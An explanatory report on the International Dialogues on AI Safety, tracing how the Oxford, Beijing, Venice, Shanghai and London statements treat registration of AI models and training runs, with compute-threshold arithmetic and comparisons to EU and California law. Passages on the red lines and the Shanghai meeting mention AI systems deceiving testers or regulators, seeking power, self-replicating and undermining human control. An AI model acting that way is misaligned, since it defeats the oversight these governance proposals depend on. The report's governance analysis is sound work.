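# Chinese scientists' support for registering AI models above a threshold in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

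## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and what is threshold-based registration?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings where scientists and governance experts from China, the West and a few other places discuss the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Participants end each meeting by signing a joint statement, which the organisers publish. Five meetings took place between October 2023 and April 2026. At the first three, the signatories asked governments to register powerful AI models, and in Beijing in March 2024 they also asked for registration of the training runs that produce such models. Several prominent Chinese computer scientists were among the signatories.

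### Founders, organisers and money

Four computer scientists convened the series. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Yao and Zhang work in China, so Chinese scientists have helped convene the series from the start. All four attended the most recent meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

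FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the first meeting with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, as its staff reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, has run the series since then. The Forum started in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI and had become an independent American non-profit by May 2025, when FAR.AI announced the change in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, took a seat on its board. The Forum finds a partner for each meeting. Its partners in China have included two state-backed bodies, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2024 and the Shanghai AI Lab in 2025.

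Part of the money comes from American foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures records two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy, both recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The organisers state on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

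*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers of such meetings to seek non-partisan funding, citing the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. IDAIS is open to the opposite criticism, since a sceptic in Beijing could point to its American donors, though its Chinese co-hosts presumably weaken that objection.

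### The five meetings

- Oxford, 18–20 October 2023. The participants met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).
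- Beijing, 10–11 March 2024. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, and named registration as an immediate step towards enforcing them.
- Venice, early September 2024. The participants described AI safety as a global public good and listed model registration among the measures that states should adopt to prepare for an emergency.
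- Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025. The subject was deception by AI systems and the chance that they escape human control. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for red lines that outsiders can verify.
- London, 17–19 April 2026. Meeting at the Royal Society, the participants turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse by people with few resources. They proposed thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release, according to the bilingual text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

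In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing their research agendas and possible forms of regulation, and agreed their statement at the end of it. On the second day they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, as FAR.AI, one of the organisers, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, the opening sessions covered verification, national AI safety institutes and warning thresholds. Policymakers and other public figures, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined after the scientists had written their statement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Shanghai participants also took their finished statement to Chinese officials and executives.

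On this account, officials receive a finished text and do not negotiate its wording, so the statements are better evidence of what the scientists think than of what any ministry would accept. However, consensus drafting requires dozens of people to be willing to sign every sentence, and general wording is easier to agree on than a number.

### Track 2 dialogue and the weight of a signature

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, governments negotiate and can bind themselves. Track 1.5 mixes outside experts with officials who attend in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 brings together private individuals from different states to discuss matters their governments also deal with, and nobody present has authority to commit a government. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track 2" in 1981. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Track 2 participants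 usually know their government's position but don't have to defend it, so they can try out ideas that officials could not.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, classes the Oxford and Beijing meetings as Track 2. The label fits a little loosely, because Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed the Venice statement, and the presentations to officials come close to Track 1.5. But as far as the organisers' accounts show, no government sent a delegation with instructions to agree a text.

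Participants in Track 2 dialogues speak in a personal capacity, even if they have close contacts with government. The release from Ditchley Park lists each signatory's posts beside their name. Yao appears as a dean at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin as a dean and former company president. These posts identify the signatories and do not mean that Tsinghua endorsed the statement. A signature does not oblige an employer to change what it does or a ministry to draft a rule, but it gives the signatory a public position that colleagues and officials can quote back later. Guest and colleagues saw another use for published statements. If experts in each country can see that experts in the other share their fears, it is harder for either side to assume that the other would not match its precautions.

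Signatures can still differ in what they indicate under this convention. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than American participants, because the Chinese state has more influence over the country's universities and companies. They said that BAAI, for example, which develops advanced models and is funded by the central and Beijing governments, arguably has no American equivalent. Pugwash had the same imbalance, with Soviet scientists closer to their government than American scientists were to theirs. This closeness makes a Chinese signature harder to interpret, because the signatory may know what officials would tolerate or may have felt less free to speak.

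Unofficial talks have sometimes led to official agreements. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as unofficial (Track 2) talks and ended as official (Track 1) negotiations. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares IDAIS with the older Pugwash conferences and credits Pugwash with influencing agreements including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In each case, governments had to take over before anything became binding. The evidence that the AI dialogues have had influence is weaker. ITU reports that Track 2 statements have informed official negotiations, but its source is a paper whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum.

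### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a long computation in which many chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. A cluster of chips that sustains 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second performs 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster half as fast needs twenty-three days, but both runs count the same under a rule written in FLOP.

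A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act uses such thresholds, as did a former American executive order. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports them because computation is countable and developers cannot train a leading model without a great deal of it. Regulators can also act early, since a developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it. The same paper concedes that computation is only an indirect proxy for risk, and it favours letting regulators revise the threshold quickly, as the European Commission can. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold partly as an initial filter, which identifies with little effort the models that deserve a closer look.

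A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a rule applies. A regulator might set one at the point where a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Capability thresholds track the dangers people worry about much more closely than compute thresholds do. But nobody can test a model before some version of it exists, and testers find only the abilities they think to look for. The Oxford signatories chose a capability threshold for registration, while the Beijing statement refers to "compute or capability thresholds".

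### Registration, licensing and filing

Threshold-based registration requires developers to enter a model or training run in a government register once it passes a compute or capability threshold. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes the register as a central national database of the most advanced models. The idea predates the first dialogue. In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) presented registration in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* as a simple first step towards basic information about who is building what. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, signed the Ditchley Park statement three months later, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, signed the Venice statement. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) still treats registration as infrastructure that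 a state needs before it can make and apply rules about AI.

Under plain registration a developer only has to inform the state, whereas under licensing it needs the state's approval, which may be refused. When Guest and colleagues suggested topics for a safety dialogue, their outline plan combined licences for the largest training runs with safety evaluations before release and the tracking of large computing clusters. Registration is much less demanding for developers and regulators, which may be why scientists from rival states could agree on it. However, the Beijing signatories wanted registration to give governments some means of stopping dangerous models as well as information about them, and a register with that power begins to resemble a licence.

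China already has a procedure called filing, or *bei'an*, which English speakers often translate as registration. Providers must submit an algorithm or AI service to the internet regulator if they offer certain services to the public, whatever the size of the model. A modest public chatbot may therefore have to be filed even if its model is far below any threshold the scientists have in mind. A laboratory that trains an enormous model only for internal use has no public service to file, although a threshold-based register is meant to cover such models. The Chinese text of the Oxford statement uses *zhuce* for registration, not *bei'an*.

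### Why the signatories' standing matters

In December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* urged the British government to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI, and warned that it would need the support of both the United States and China. A government seeking that support has to guess what China might accept. Registration is a natural starting point, because a state cannot make credible promises about large training runs on its territory without knowing which ones are taking place. The Venice signatories anticipated this problem and proposed research into ways for states to check one another's declarations of significant training runs.

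Such a government might misread the signatures of senior Chinese scientists under a call for registration. It might take them for official policy and build a proposal on support that does not exist in Beijing, or dismiss them as private opinion and miss an early sign of where policy is going. There is some precedent for scientists' views gaining wider influence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and describes how well-placed advocates later helped carry their concern into a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. A foreign negotiator therefore needs to know how far the Chinese IDAIS signatories' call to register powerful models reflects official policy.

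## What does each statement say about registration?

The signatories asked for registration in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but the terms changed each time. In Oxford they included copies of open-source models, in Beijing they added training runs and a compute threshold, and in Venice they set no threshold. The London statement of April 2026 has no registration clause, and the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement does not mention one.

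| Statement | What goes on the register | What triggers the duty | Who keeps the register | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | The creation, sale or use of models, including open-source copies and derivatives | A capability threshold | National governments | Seeing risks as they emerge |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI models and training runs | A compute or capability threshold | National governments | Seeing the most advanced AI in the country, and having means to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating |
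| Venice, September 2024 | Models | No threshold given for registration | National AI safety authorities, while an international body makes sure that states adopt the measure | Preparing for catastrophic risks |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Nothing, on the organisers' summary | – | – | – |
| London, April 2026 | Nothing | Cyber capability thresholds trigger testing and delayed release instead | – | – |

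### Models, copies and training runs

The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the Oxford statement in English and Chinese. The statement's registration clause covers "the creation, sale or use of models" above the threshold. Read literally, it would require three registrations if a laboratory created a model, a cloud company sold access to it, and a bank used it to answer customers.

The signatories also called for registering "open-source copies and derivatives". When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, and training that copy further produces a derivative. A student who adapted a sufficiently capable model at home would therefore have to register it. Perhaps the signatories only wanted to stop developers from avoiding registration by giving their models away, but the clause contains no such limit.

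In the Beijing statement, the International Dialogues on AI Safety signatories asked for registration of "AI models and training runs". They did not mention sale, use or open-source copies. The new element was the training run. Under the Oxford clause, a developer could finish a very large model before anyone established that it had passed the threshold, because testers need a working version to examine. If the developer has to register the run, the government can learn about the model during training.

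The Beijing statement is therefore the most complete for a government that wants to know early what laboratories are building, while the Oxford statement covers more of what happens to a model afterwards. The Oxford signatories called for "mandatory" registration but gave no date. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to act "immediately" and left out the word "mandatory", though a voluntary register could hardly have served their purpose.

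IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), reduces the earlier demand to the phrase "model registration". The phrase appears twice, both times in a list with disclosure and "tripwires", which are presumably warning signs that states would agree on in advance as grounds for action. The clause does not cover training runs, which come up only in the later passage on verification research, as "declarations of significant training runs" that states might one day check.

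A state cannot declare its significant training runs unless it knows about them, and a domestic register like the one proposed in Beijing would be the simplest way to find out. The Venice signatories may therefore have assumed that states would keep such a register, but this is an inference, since they did not make the connection themselves.

### Where the thresholds apply

Only the Beijing signatories proposed a compute threshold for registration. Their phrase "compute or capability thresholds" could mean that each government chooses one kind of threshold, or that it registers any model that passes either. If a developer used little compute to train a model that turned out to be very good at finding software flaws, a government with only a compute threshold would not register it, but one that registered models that passed either threshold would.

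ITU lists compute thresholds and model registration together as subjects on which Track 2 dialogues have developed good practice. Among the IDAIS statements, that pairing fits Beijing, but Oxford's threshold was based on capability, and the Venice signatories attached no threshold to registration. They presumably had advanced systems in mind, because the whole statement is about preparing for them. Strictly, though, "threshold-based registration" describes the Oxford and Beijing demands, and applying it to Venice adds a condition that the text doesn't state.

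The Venice statement proposes thresholds for a purpose other than registration. These early-warning thresholds are levels of capability that show a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line. Models below them would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would face much stricter requirements, beginning with a safety case. This is a reasoned argument, backed by quantitative analysis, that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers already write safety cases in other fields where failures kill people.

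One of the Beijing red lines rules out systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. A regulator might set the early-warning threshold for it at the point where a model can perform most steps of such an attack but still needs a person to connect them. The Venice signatories thought that once a model reached that threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.

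That is a form of licensing, which goes well beyond registration. The Venice signatories said less than their predecessors about the register and more about what should happen to the most capable models. The demands as a whole became stricter between March and September 2024, even though the registration clause on its own reads as softer.

### Who keeps the register, and what it is for

In all three texts the register is national. The Oxford signatories placed it under "domestic regulation" and the Beijing signatories called it "domestic registration". Neither group specified what type of agency would run it.

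The signatories wrote that the Oxford register would give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models, and the developers would give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. A separate passage on enforcement required any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. The signatories may have wanted to register open-source copies because a regulator cannot shut down a copy it cannot find, though they did not give that reason.

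The Beijing signatories asked in a single sentence for both visibility and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". They also proposed that domestic regulators adopt globally aligned requirements, that an international audit judge whether each country's rules met the common standard, and that access to global markets depend on the result. They did not say whether the standard would include registration, but if it did, a country without a register could lose markets for its AI products.

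The Venice statement is clearer on that question. Its signatories wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures", including model registration. The body would help countries develop and audit their rules but would not hold the register itself. It could later set standards for verifying compliance, which states could enforce on one another through rewards and penalties, again including access to markets.

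Registration began as a domestic reform that any government could carry out alone, but in the Venice statement it became an obligation that states would have to one another. The Venice version is more useful to a foreign negotiator because it gives other countries a reason to expect that China or the United States would keep its register going. It is also much harder to achieve, since governments would first have to create the institution it depends on.

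### The red lines

The Oxford signatories wanted clear red lines but did not propose any. The Beijing signatories wrote the list, which they described as non-exhaustive:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not have the ability to make copies of itself, or to make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and take part. Building a new system that is at least about as able counts too.
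- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
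- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

Most of these red lines concern what a system can do, but the one on power seeking concerns what it does. Gardels misses this distinction when he describes the list as a ban on systems that can, among other things, seek power. The distinction matters for a register with a capability threshold because testers can measure how good a model is at cyberattacks, and a regulator can set the threshold safely below the red line. A tendency to gather influence may appear only once the model is in use, so a capability test could miss it.

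The Beijing signatories said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A register would let the regulator identify the developers who had to meet this requirement. The Venice signatories kept the requirement and referred back to the Beijing list of red lines.

### Shanghai: an omission in the summaries

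IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' account of the Shanghai meeting, lists three demands. Governments should require safety assurance from developers, through rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should set red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, gives the same three demands, and neither account mentions registration.

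The omission of registration from the Shanghai summary shows that it was not one of the headline demands, but the full text could still mention it in passing. The organisers also left registration out of their short summaries of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, although all three full texts contain it. The Beijing summary includes it only under "a series of measures" for keeping systems behind the red lines. Concordia AI also remarked that much of the Shanghai text echoes earlier statements.

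According to *WAIC 2025* (2025), from the Chinese financial news site Gelonghui, the first demand would require frontier models to pass safety evaluations before deployment, with third-party assessments, a means of switching the model off at any time and mandatory disclosure of risks. Mandatory disclosure is the closest to registration of the measures in these accounts, because a developer that reports a model's risks to a regulator also reveals that the model exists. But the developer would report these risks when preparing to release the model, so a company that trained a model only for its own use might never have to report it.

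The Shanghai statement is good evidence that its signatories supported compulsory testing, which is related to registration and in some ways a stronger demand. On these accounts, it is not evidence that senior Chinese scientists support registration, though people often group it with the earlier statements as if it were.

### London: testing and delay

Tsinghua AIR published the London statement in full in both languages. Neither version contains a call to register models or training runs, or any mention of compute thresholds or red lines. The signatories were concerned with criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons.

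The signatories' closest equivalent to a registration clause concerns cyberattacks. They wanted governments and developers to jointly set "frontier cyber capability thresholds". A model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment, and its release would be delayed if the results warranted it, to give defenders time to repair the weaknesses the model could exploit. They wanted these rules set in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

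They proposed tiers of oversight for biology, like the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The authorities would get early access to systems that might substantially help an attacker, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

A government with such powers could do more than one that only kept a register, because it could hold back a release. But it would learn about a model later, since testing before deployment begins when a developer has a finished or nearly finished model and wants to offer it to others. The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to know about the training run. Between March 2024 and April 2026, the point at which a developer would have to inform the government moved from training towards release. Under the London proposals, a government would learn little about a powerful model that its developer kept for internal use.

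The signatories' position on open-source models also changed. In Oxford they assumed that governments could register copies and derivatives after release. In London they described the release of an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, as irreversible, and treated this as a reason for delay. The London position is more realistic, because a register of downloaded copies would depend on every user coming forward, and a malicious user has no reason to do so.

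The only identity checks the London signatories called for were on users. They said developers of models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities should control access, for instance by verifying identities. Until better defences exist, they wanted only vetted people, such as researchers at approved institutions, to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities. They focused on users because they were worried about misuse. A government may know which company trained a model and still not know that a criminal is using it to attack a hospital.

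### The Chinese and English wording

The Chinese version of the Oxford statement demands *qiangzhi zhuce* (compulsory registration), which is as strong as the English wording. The two versions differ slightly in what must be registered, since the English clause covers "models" and the Chinese one covers AI systems (*xitong*). A system can include the software and tools around a model, so two products that run on the same model might count as two systems. The Chinese clause also allows for several capability thresholds, while the English one has a single threshold.

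A larger difference appears in the passage on red lines. In the English version, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. In the Chinese version, they must prove this to regulators to obtain their approval (*pizhun*), both while training the most advanced models and before deployment. The Chinese wording implies that a developer has to wait for permission, whereas under the English wording an unsatisfied regulator might only ask for more evidence. The Chinese version therefore reads more like a licensing scheme.

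The Venice statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), again uses *zhuce* for model registration. The Chinese text describes a registration and disclosure system (*zhidu*), a word that suggests a standing institution more strongly than the bare English phrase does. The "minimal set" of measures becomes a "basic" set. The translators used *shenbao*, the ordinary word for declaring goods to customs or income to the tax office, for declarations of training runs. None of these terms is *bei'an*, the word for China's filing procedure, so the Chinese text gives no sign that the signatories thought that procedure already met their demand.

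The English and Chinese summaries of the Venice statement's safety assurance proposal differ on when developers would have to make a safety case. The English summary says they would do so before deploying a model whose capabilities exceed the threshold. The Chinese summary leaves out deployment, so the duty seems to arise as soon as the model passes the threshold, even if the developer never releases it.

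These differences don't support strong conclusions. Tsinghua AIR labels the English texts as the originals and the Chinese versions of the Venice and London statements as official translations, and the translators were not always exact. At the end of the London statement, the English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Nobody would have negotiated that discrepancy. The reference to approval in the Oxford text could likewise come from a translator trying to write idiomatically. Still, Tsinghua AIR published the same wording as the Berkeley centre, and Chinese officials who read the statement in their own language would have seen the stricter version.

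### Why the demand changed

The explanations on record discuss the change of subject between meetings, but not registration. In *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, published on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, 古 (2025) contrasted the Beijing and Shanghai statements. The Beijing statement covered defining risks, governance, evaluation and cooperation, and called for restraints on the industry to prevent misuse. The Shanghai statement focused on keeping general-purpose AI aligned with human intentions and under human control.

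The contrast fairly describes the statements' emphasis, but 古 overstated it by presenting the Shanghai statement as the first call of its kind. The Oxford signatories had already written that advanced systems must be demonstrably aligned with their designers' intent and under sufficient human control.

Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had placed the risks mostly in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI took this change as a sign of greater urgency. The London signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and thought that some damage was already likely.

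Urgency could explain why registration dropped out of the statements, though this is an inference. A register gives a government information it can act on later. Scientists who expect serious attacks within twelve months will probably focus on measures that prevent harm directly, such as repairing critical systems or delaying a release.

The subject of the Shanghai meeting suggests a second possible reason. A capability threshold works only if tests reveal what a model can do. A model that can deceive its testers may appear to fall below the threshold and stay off the register. That would be a good argument for systems that are safe by design, but not for abandoning the Beijing proposal altogether, because a regulator can count the operations used to train a model regardless of how the model behaves.

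Registration may also have come to seem too obvious to mention. A government cannot require safety evaluations of a model it does not know about, so the Shanghai and London demands both depend on developers making themselves known in some way. However, neither demand requires developers to do so during training, which the Beijing signatories had explicitly requested.

Turnover among participants is a less likely cause. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed the first four statements, according to the organisers' lists, and Tsinghua University names all three among the London signatories. The group also doesn't appear to have lost interest in regulation, since the London signatories asked for binding rules and delayed releases. They may have found registration of training runs harder to agree on, because companies would have to tell a government about unfinished work. But the founder of Zhipu AI and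 ByteDance's head of research both signed the Beijing statement, so at least some people inside Chinese AI companies found the idea acceptable in 2024.

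## How would the proposed registration work, and what does it leave undefined?

The scientists described what a register should achieve but left governments to decide most of how it would work. None of their statements gives a number for a compute or capability threshold. The Beijing statement comes closest to a complete scheme. When a training run or model meets the threshold, the developer registers it. The government then knows what exists and can restrict a dangerous model. An international audit checks the country's rules, and access to foreign markets depends on the result.

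### From a planned run to a foreign market

The International Dialogues on AI Safety signatories wanted laboratories to register if a training run was above "certain" thresholds. They did not specify a figure, or say whether a laboratory should register when it books the chips, starts training or finishes. Under European law, providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting that it will, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Companies allocate computing power for large runs well in advance, so this duty can begin before training starts.

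The signatories did not say who would register a model. The developer is the obvious choice because it knows the model's design, though a government could also make data centres report large computing jobs and compare their figures with the developer's. The signatories also did not list what an entry should contain. A useful entry would need at least the developer's name, the location of the chips, the planned amount of computation and the expected finishing date, with test results added once the model existed. Developers would also have to update their entries, because a laboratory that doubles its training data halfway through a run doubles the computation and may cross a threshold it had expected to stay under.

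Registration informs the government only if officials can understand and check what developers file. The European Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to be able to control the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models. Distribution would include selling access to a model or publishing its weights, and operation would include running it on the company's own servers. The phrase does not mention training, so a government that followed the text closely would learn about a training run while it was under way but would have no stated power to stop it. The Venice signatories partly filled this gap by proposing expert approval before further training. The Beijing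 signatories also did not say who would decide which models are dangerous, or on what evidence. In the EU, the Commission decides, and it can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The international audit would examine a country's regulations. If the auditors read only the law, a country with a strong law could pass even if almost no models were registered. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), suggests nuclear power as a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency outlines which regulators each country should have and what powers they should hold, such as inspecting plants and withdrawing licences, and leaves the details to the country. AI auditors following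 this model would check whether a national regulator can find and inspect a large training run.

The scheme's only penalty for a state is the loss of market access, which would fall on its companies. A careful laboratory could lose its foreign customers because its government had failed an audit. Another question is who writes the standard. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some firms and control access to markets. Anyone in Beijing who shares that view will want to know who chose the auditors. CFG proposes a reward instead of a penalty. Other countries could admit a model without further procedures if a country with adequate AI laws has declared it low-risk.

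### How large a run would count?

Developers estimate the computation in a run with a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only part of their network for any one token, so only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count.

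If the Beijing laboratory plans a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data, the sum is:

6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (30 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The laboratory would need to train a model of the same size on about 167 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

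The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not justify the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models itself, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold dates from 2023. A review was among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but in April it had still not committed to doing so, and tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming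 test* (2026). The July 2026 amendments to the Act postponed other duties but did not change the threshold, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, took its present form in September 2025. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law counts the original training run toward its threshold together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law as covering anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, so its duties can apply before a model is released. But SB 53 does not create a register. Developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and send the state reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic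 risk, according to State of California's *California SB 53* (2025).

The threshold in the California bill is also hard to change. Lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered and replaced it with an annual report to the legislature recommending changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The scientists did not say who would revise their thresholds, though fixed thresholds would also become outdated.

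For a Chinese example, the laboratory DeepSeek published the necessary figures for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. On either figure, R1 would not have reached the European threshold, although newer Chinese models may well have done so. The formula uses active parameters, and a regulator who instead used V3's total of 671 billion would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about eighteen times too much.

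Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California set much lower thresholds because they want to stop the development of superhuman AI. They drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would require approval and monitoring of training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and prohibit those above 10<sup>24</sup>.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Effect | Example run, 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
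|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> (indicative) | Documentation duties | Covered | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notification and risk assessment | Covered | Not covered unless designated |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Published safety reports | Not covered | Not covered |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Monitoring, then prohibition | Prohibited | Prohibited |

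A government could adopt any of these numbers, or one so high that no domestic company had to register, and still claim to follow the Beijing statement. The signatories had a good reason to avoid a figure, since any number chosen in March 2024 would probably need revising by now. But without a figure or a procedure for agreeing on one, two governments could endorse the statement and register different sets of models.

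### Compute against capability

A regulator can apply a compute threshold before training begins, but the amount of computation has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, partly because better software reduces the computation needed to reach the same ability. Researchers can measure this reduction using Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many tests into one score. If the threshold stays fixed, developers can build steadily more capable models without reaching it.

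Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link further. A student with 10 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens needs only 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, one-sixtieth of the example run, yet it inherits some of the stronger model's ability. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the European guidelines account for this at the lower threshold by counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it was derived from counted as one.

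Reasoning models add a third difficulty because they spend extra computation when they answer a question. A user may get a better result from the same model by letting it work for longer, but the figure for training doesn't include that computation.

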